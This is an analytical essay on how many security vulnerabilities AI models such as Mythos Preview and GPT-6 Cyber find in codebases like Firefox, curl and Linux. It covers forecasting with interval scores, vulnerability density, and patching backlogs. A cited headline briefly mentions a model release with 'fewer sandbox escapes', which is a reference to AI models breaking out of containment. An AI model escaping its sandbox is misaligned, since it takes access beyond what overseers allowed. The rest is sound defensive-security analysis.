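The harness can matter as much as the model. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) points to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model with more scaffolding did just as well as Mythos. pancake gives much of the credit for the radare2 reports to Anthropic's harness. He also thinks his own prompt, which he wrote with GPT-6.1, steered the model to obscure parts of the code.

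The Linux comparison is the best evidence of the model's own effect, since the harness stayed the same, though the budget may not have. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds results from a fixed set of challenges on real software, with no planted bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 63%. On the hard ones, the rate rose from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any in the top category. Some challenges involve exploiting a known vulnerability, so the results don't measure discovery alone. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are rough or the samples small.

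All three causes are probably at work, and a maintainer could separate them by changing one thing at a time on a saved version. For example, Mozilla could run Opus 4.6 over Firefox 149 in its current harness, with as many runs per file as Mythos Preview had. Anything Opus 4.6 found beyond what it found the first time would be due to the harness and the budget, and the rest of the gap would be due to the model. This needn't be expensive, since Anthropic's thousand runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000.

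Running Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's model from November 2026, on Firefox 150 in Mozilla's own harness would test the April search better than GPT-6 Cyber's 81 finds do, because only the model would differ from that search. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 is better at discovering vulnerabilities, but this doesn't show how many Mythos Preview missed in any particular program.

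### Writing a forecast that someone can score

Chauvin's guess that searchers had found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities is hard to check against any of these results, even for Firefox. A share found converts into a number left only when we know how many finds it includes:

| Finds included | Number left if the share is 80% | Number left if the share is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's 180 | 45 | 77 |
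| Plus February's 14 and about 75 from 2025 (269) | 67 | 115 |
| Plus another nine years at the 2025 rate (about 940) | 235 | 403 |

GPT-6 Cyber's 81 finds are above the first range, inside the second and far below the third. The guess also covered every codebase that Mythos Preview had reviewed, and Firefox might be unusual, so we can't call the guess right or wrong.

It is easier to score a forecast about what a later search will find than one about what is left, because nobody ever observes what is left. The forecast should depend on the search taking place, and on its size. Otherwise a forecaster could be right merely because nobody looked. With invented numbers, a forecast for Firefox might read:

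> If a model released in 2027 makes at least 20 complete passes over the C++ files of Firefox 150, there is an 80% chance it will find 30 to 200 vulnerabilities that Mozilla rates sec-high or sec-critical and that nobody had reported when Firefox 150 came out.

Running the later model on the saved version of the code ensures that none of the bugs it finds come from code added since. If the later search covers the current code instead, the team has to trace each bug to the change that introduced it, as curl already does. The forecast should also specify which date's severity ratings count, so that later re-ratings, like the 30 in Firefox, don't change the result.

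Once the results are in, it isn't enough to check whether the number fell inside the range, since a range of zero to a million would always pass. Statisticians use an *interval score*, which penalises both wide ranges and misses. For an 80% range, it is

*score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the result missed it*

A lower score is better. The factor of 10 is 2 divided by 0.2, the chance the forecaster gave to a miss. For a 90% range, it would be 20. With this factor, forecasters get the best average score by giving the range they believe.

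For vulnerabilities it makes sense to measure both distances in doublings, because the difference between 10 and 20 bugs matters more than the difference between 400 and 410. (If a search might find none, adding one to every number avoids the logarithm of zero.) These invented forecasts for Firefox show how it works:

| 80% range | Result | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
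| 50 to 120 | 81 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 10 to 400 | 81 | 5.3 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 20 to 60 | 81 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 2 to 10 | 180 | 2.3 | 41.7 | 44.0 |

The third forecaster was confident but missed by a small margin, and did slightly worse than the second, whose range was almost too wide to be useful. The last row is roughly what a team might have forecast in February if it had trusted an estimate of 80% recall.

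One result is weak evidence of how good a forecaster or a method is. If someone gives 20 well-calibrated 80% ranges, about 16 should contain the result, and 12 or fewer would do so only about 3% of the time. But this test requires the 20 results to be reasonably independent. If they come from 20 codebases searched by the same new model, and that model is much stronger than anyone expected, most of the ranges will fail together, so the results are closer to a single test than to 20. It is better to spread the forecasts over several releases from different companies.

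## Whether later models must find fewer latent vulnerabilities

In June 2026 Chauvin argued that no future model will ever find as many latent vulnerabilities as Mythos Preview did. Written out step by step, the argument is:

1. Mythos Preview, earlier models and techniques such as fuzzing have together found about 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the codebases that Mythos Preview reviewed.
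2. Only 20–30% therefore remain for all later models to find.
3. Mythos Preview alone found a larger share than that, so no later model can match it.

Chauvin calls the percentage "my best guess" and didn't calculate it from recall, overlap or repeated runs. He thinks it is also reasonable to expect each generation of models to keep finding more elaborate vulnerabilities.

Chauvin has two reasons for it. First, nobody had searched most of these codebases for vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview found thousands that earlier models hadn't, but largely because nobody had used those models to look for them. Second, a vulnerability, unlike an exploit, is often easy to spot for someone who is looking for it and reading the right lines. Results he cites from *eyeballvul*, the benchmark of published vulnerabilities, suggest that severe ones tend to be superficial. He includes most memory corruption in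 this group, along with injection bugs, in which a program treats an attacker's text as a command.

Chauvin makes three exceptions:

- **Use-after-free bugs**, in which a program keeps using memory that it has already released.
- **Race conditions**, which cause a fault only when two operations happen in an unlucky order.
- **Weaknesses in cryptographic protocols.** Chauvin is least sure how many of these remain for better models to find.

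The first reason holds for only some of the code. Anthropic has published bugs in OpenSSL, nginx, Wireshark and the Linux kernel, which people had searched for years. But a long search can cover little of a project's code, as with GStreamer, where seven years of fuzzing reached about 19%.

The evidence from *eyeballvul* for the second reason is weaker than it looks, because published vulnerabilities tend to be the easier ones to find. The Windows study is better evidence, since Microsoft had fixed a far larger share of the AI models' severe findings than of those that could only crash the system. This may be because severe bugs are easier to find, or because Microsoft looks harder for them.

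Chauvin's exceptions include many severe bugs. Use-after-free is one of the two symptoms that Mozilla names when explaining its sec-high rating. Mozilla published a somewhat arbitrary sample of 12 bugs from its AI search. Five are use-after-free bugs, and two of those five also depend on a race condition. The sample shows that AI models can find such bugs, but not what share they miss.

Anthropic's list of about 95 public CVE entries, as of 2 November, has the same limitation. Nearly half are writes outside allocated memory, about one in six is a use-after-free bug, and none is labeled a race condition. That could mean the code has few race conditions or that the models overlook them.

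### When the conclusion follows from the percentage

Let *f* be the share of severe vulnerabilities found by everyone up to and including Mythos Preview, and *p* the share that earlier searchers had already found. Mythos Preview then found *f − p*, and *1 − f* remains. No later model can match it if

*f − p > 1 − f*

which is the same as

*p < 2f − 1*

If *f* is 70%, the earlier share has to be below 40%. If *f* is 80%, it has to be below 60%. For a program with 100 severe vulnerabilities, the possibilities look like this:

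| Found before Mythos Preview | Found by Mythos Preview if *f* = 70% (30 left) | Found by Mythos Preview if *f* = 80% (20 left) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 80 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 |
| 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 60 | 10 | 20 |

This condition is strict because it allows for one later model finding everything that remains. If the best later model could find only half of that, the limits on *p* would rise to 55% and 70%.

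The conclusion can therefore fail for a heavily fuzzed program and still hold for a large collection of code. Suppose Mythos Preview reviews nine projects that nobody had examined, with 20 severe vulnerabilities each, and one heavily fuzzed program with 100, of which earlier searchers had found 60. If *f* is 75% everywhere, Mythos Preview finds 135 in the nine projects and leaves 45. In the fuzzed program it finds 15 and leaves 25, so a later model could find more there. Over all ten, it finds 150 and leaves 70, so a later model must find fewer in total.

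Chauvin doesn't give a value for *p*, which depends on how far back the count goes. In Firefox, if the 70–80% includes only other finds since the start of 2025, at most 115 severe vulnerabilities were left. That is fewer than the 180 Mythos Preview found, so the conclusion follows. If it includes ten years of finds, at least 235 were left, and the conclusion doesn't follow. The conclusion therefore depends on whether Mythos Preview found more vulnerabilities than it left, which can't be determined from the percentage alone.

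The conclusion has held so far in Firefox, where GPT-6 Cyber found 81 severe vulnerabilities, fewer than 180. It has failed in curl for vulnerabilities in general. Mythos Preview found only one, and the maintainers later accepted five from Anthropic's scanning service. Few of curl's recent vulnerabilities are severe, so this is weak evidence about severe ones.

### Subtler bugs with each generation

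The inequality assumes that the total stays the same, but a better model may find bugs that no earlier searcher could. If Chauvin's percentage describes only what searchers like Mythos Preview could find, it does not limit how many bugs a successor could find.

Suppose the successor's findable total is *g* times as large. It could then find up to *g − f*, and Mythos Preview's count is safe only if

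*g < 2f − p*

With *f* at 75% and *p* at 20%, the limit is 1.3. A successor that could find over 30% more bugs might beat Mythos Preview on the same code. If nobody had examined the code before, the limit would be 1.5.

However, an endless supply of subtler bugs wouldn't by itself prove Chauvin's conclusion wrong. If each new generation of models could always find everything its predecessors could, plus another 100 vulnerabilities, a fifth-generation model searching unexamined code would find 500, including the 400 that earlier generations could have found. The sixth would then find only 100 more. If the fourth generation had already searched the code, though, the fifth and sixth would find 100 each.

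So Chauvin's first reason could be enough to support the conclusion even if the 70–80% figure is far too high. The reason is strongest for projects that had not been seriously searched before Mythos Preview, and weak for those that other good tools had just searched. The conclusion also applies only to each later model individually. In the example, the next five generations would together find another 500.

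The Linux kernel is the most serious counterexample. WeLiveSecurity cites a June report in The Washington Post that Mythos had found 479 vulnerabilities in the kernel. OpenAI's October search confirmed 1,724. Even if OpenAI's model had found all 479 again, the other 1,245 would be more than twice Mythos's count.

The comparison is less certain for severe vulnerabilities, because Mythos's 479 finds came without severity ratings. OpenAI's model exploited 948 of its finds to gain full control of the machine. Mythos would have found more severe vulnerabilities than OpenAI's model added only if nearly all of its 479 were equally serious and OpenAI's model had found nearly all of them again. Chauvin could fairly reply that Mythos may not have finished searching the kernel. But then "reviewed codebases" has to mean code that a model has searched thoroughly, and nobody has published a list of that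 code.

### Mozilla's case for an end to the supply

In April, Mozilla went further than Chauvin, writing that defects are finite and that defenders "can finally find them all". Knowing that the total is finite helps little in estimating how many defects remain, since the total could still be ten times the number found.

Mozilla reported that its engineers had seen no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos Preview can't, and no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. They don't expect future models to discover entirely new forms of vulnerability that people can't understand, because programmers build software like Firefox in separate parts so that people can reason about it.

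If they are right, later models shouldn't sharply increase the findable total by discovering a new type of flaw. The total could still grow a great deal, because a bug can be easy to understand once explained but very hard to find beforehand. Mozilla's experts judged the bugs after seeing the model's reports, so their judgement is better evidence of whether people can understand the bugs than of how long people would take to find them.

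Readers of the Linux news site LWN debated this in the comments on LWN's *Firefox* (2026). One suggested that if models can find no more than a talented person with infinite patience could, they are already near that limit. Another replied that a person with truly infinite patience could prove the whole program correct, piece by piece. A model can therefore be as good at finding bugs as elite humans are and still fall far short of what one of them could find with unlimited time.

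A third reader objected that Mozilla had no proper baseline, because it hadn't reported running Opus 4.6 on the same code in the same setup. That comparison would also help test Chauvin's argument. If Opus 4.6 could have found only a few of the 271 bugs, the newer model was a large improvement, and the model after it might be too.

Mozilla was more cautious in May, when its engineers wrote that they hadn't yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs. In a footnote to the April post, Mozilla also warned that AI-written code may become too complex for people to understand, so that bugs grow more complex as fast as models get better at finding them. Mozilla's argument therefore depends on people keeping their code comprehensible.

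Other security writers also expect a decline eventually, but they are less confident than Chauvin that the peak has passed. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, written in April, Schneier presumes that AI will clear out the obvious vulnerabilities first and leave subtle ones. He says it is unknown how plentiful vulnerabilities are and whether AI will find the obscure ones.

By September, Microsoft had set a record with about 972 fixes in one monthly update. In a post that month in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, Schneier predicted that the number of vulnerabilities found would keep rising as models improve, then fall as the vulnerabilities run out. He said nobody knows how high the number will go or when it will start to fall. WeLiveSecurity also says discovery may be heading for a peak, but that this could be "misplaced optimism". None of these writers gives a percentage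 to compare with Chauvin's.

The forecasts don't necessarily conflict. Because more people are searching more software, industry-wide totals can rise for years even while each new model finds fewer vulnerabilities in each codebase.

### Sparse and dense vulnerabilities

Whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities makes software safer depends on how many there are. Schneier (2014) argued in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that if vulnerabilities are sparse, defenders can find and fix most of them, and every fix takes one away from attackers. If they are plentiful, as he thought they were, two countries searching the same software will mostly find different ones, so fixing the ones you find hardly hinders anyone else.

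Geer (2015) wrote in *The Undiscovered* that removing one vulnerability is a clear improvement if vulnerabilities are "sparse", say six in total, but makes no detectable difference if they are "dense", say six thousand. Geer asked whether, in the dense case, software makers should skip patching and instead change their software so quickly that attackers can't keep up.

Early estimates of vulnerability density depended on what the tools of the time could find. Geer (2019) cites a figure from Veracode, a code-scanning company, of 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. At that density, curl's 185,000 lines would contain about 18, but the project confirmed 81 in 2026 alone. Most of these were minor, and Veracode may have counted differently.

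Chauvin uses "sparse" and "dense" to describe the search rather than the bugs. When people had to do the searching, attackers and defenders each covered a small part of the code, which he calls sparse sampling. They rarely found the same vulnerabilities, so attackers could use nearly everything they found. AI makes dense sampling possible, in which each side covers most of the code and defenders have already found most of what attackers find.

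Suppose a program has *N* vulnerabilities, each side independently finds a share *s* of them, and defenders fix all of theirs. Attackers can then use

*N × s × (1 − s)*

For a program with 1,000 vulnerabilities, this gives:

| Share each side finds | Attackers find | Attackers can still use |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 48 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 80% | 800 | 160 |
| 95% | 950 | 48 |
| 99% | 990 | 10 |

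If both sides improve together, attackers are better off for a long time before they are worse off. When each side finds 80% of the vulnerabilities, the top of Chauvin's range, attackers can use more than three times as many as when each side finds 5%. Defenders don't get back to where they started until both sides find 95%. Defenders do much better if they get good models first, which was the aim of Project Glasswing.

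Defenders also do better if both sides find the same vulnerabilities. If half of the 1,000 vulnerabilities are so easy that both sides always find them, and each side finds 60% of the rest, each still finds 800, but attackers can use only 120 instead of 160. Chauvin expects attackers and defenders who run the same model over the same code to find mostly the same vulnerabilities. Schneier, in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, made a similar point about people. Heartbleed, a severe bug in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days of each other.

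But attackers can try to avoid the overlap. Chauvin notes that OSS-Fuzz publishes reports on which code its fuzzers reach, and that attackers concentrate on the code they miss. Attackers could do the same with AI searches if they could tell which files or types of bug the defenders had skipped.

Attackers have also been short of people who can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. Geer cites the security researcher Dave Aitel's argument that it is these people who are scarce, not vulnerabilities. Chauvin's figures for 2025 fit this argument. About 4,000 vulnerabilities had published ratings of critical, while CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added only about 240 vulnerabilities to its catalogue of those that attackers had used. If AI removes the shortage of skilled people, attackers could do more harm with fewer vulnerabilities.

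### Software that no model has searched

Chauvin's percentage applies only to the codebases that Mythos Preview reviewed. In other codebases, the share of vulnerabilities found by AI could be close to zero, and a later model could easily find more than Mythos Preview did just by searching more software.

By May, Anthropic's scan had covered just over 1,000 open-source projects and found an estimated 3,870 severe vulnerabilities. A later model could exceed that total without being better at finding bugs if it searched 5,000 smaller projects and found just one severe vulnerability in each. By early November, VulnCheck had counted 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs published that year. The count excludes vulnerabilities that Anthropic's partners fixed in their own software, but it gives some idea of how much vulnerability discovery happens elsewhere.

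Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) argued that vulnerabilities are sparse in a program like OpenSSL or Chrome, so persistent searching makes that program safer. It also argued that the world contains so much code, which changes so fast, that all the fixes hardly reduce the total number of vulnerabilities. The maintainer of a well-searched program can therefore expect each new model to find fewer old bugs, even if the total across the industry hardly falls.

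Much of the unsearched software is also harder to search or fix. In April, Schneier wasn't sure how well AI would do on commercial programs whose source code is secret, though he expected it to be good enough soon. Models from OpenAI and other companies have since found many defects in Windows without the source code. Schneier was more worried about internet-connected devices and industrial equipment, because their software tends to be of lower quality and much of it has no security team to update it.

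A codebase listed as reviewed can still contain a lot of unsearched code. For example, OpenAI's October search left out 93% of the Linux kernel.

### Vulnerabilities found but not fixed

A vulnerability that Anthropic has found but not reported is still latent, because the maintainers don't know about it. A later model or an attacker can also find it. The number of latent vulnerabilities therefore falls only as fast as people can check and report the findings.

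Anthropic's dashboard shows how slowly that happens. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Confirmed and reported to maintainers | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

About 4,100 of the confirmed findings had not reached maintainers through the reviewers, though some are duplicates or bugs that others had already reported. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the delay to a shortage of people to check the findings. Maintainers can also ask for unchecked findings, which moves some of the checking to them.

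Delay gives other people time to find the same bugs. In September Garrity found 18 published cases in which a project had patched the bug before Anthropic reported it. The dashboard wouldn't show cases in which an attacker had found the bug first.

VulnCheck criticized Anthropic in November for adding only 15 fixes since September, while adding nearly 12,000 findings, which brought the total number of fixes to 217. Those numbers come from the detailed ledger. The dashboard's count of patched bugs rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from 421 to 629. Garrity had already noted in September that the two records don't match.

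Even the higher count is small compared with the 4,458 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported and didn't know to be patched. At about 100 patches a month, clearing them would take nearly four years, even with no new reports. It could take much less time, since some of the unreviewed reports are probably false, maintainers will decide not to fix others, and patches for recent reports may be on the way.

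Gaynor warns in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that checking can fall so far behind that open-source maintainers burn out. Fixing then amounts to picking bugs at random and hoping that attackers don't use the rest. The result would resemble the sparse case, even if defenders had found most of the vulnerabilities. If they had found 75% of a project's vulnerabilities but fixed only one in eight of those, about the proportion of Anthropic's reports that it knows to be patched, 91% of the total would still be in the code. An attacker with the same model could use most of the vulnerabilities it found.

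Firefox shows that a well-staffed project can avoid this. More than 100 people contributed code to its clean-up, and Mozilla shipped fixes for all 271 of the bugs it announced in April. But as Chauvin points out, attackers can use a patch to locate the vulnerability it fixes, which puts anyone who hasn't installed the patch at greater risk. Some older devices can't install patches, so a vulnerability that has been removed from the current source code can remain on those devices for as long as they are in use.
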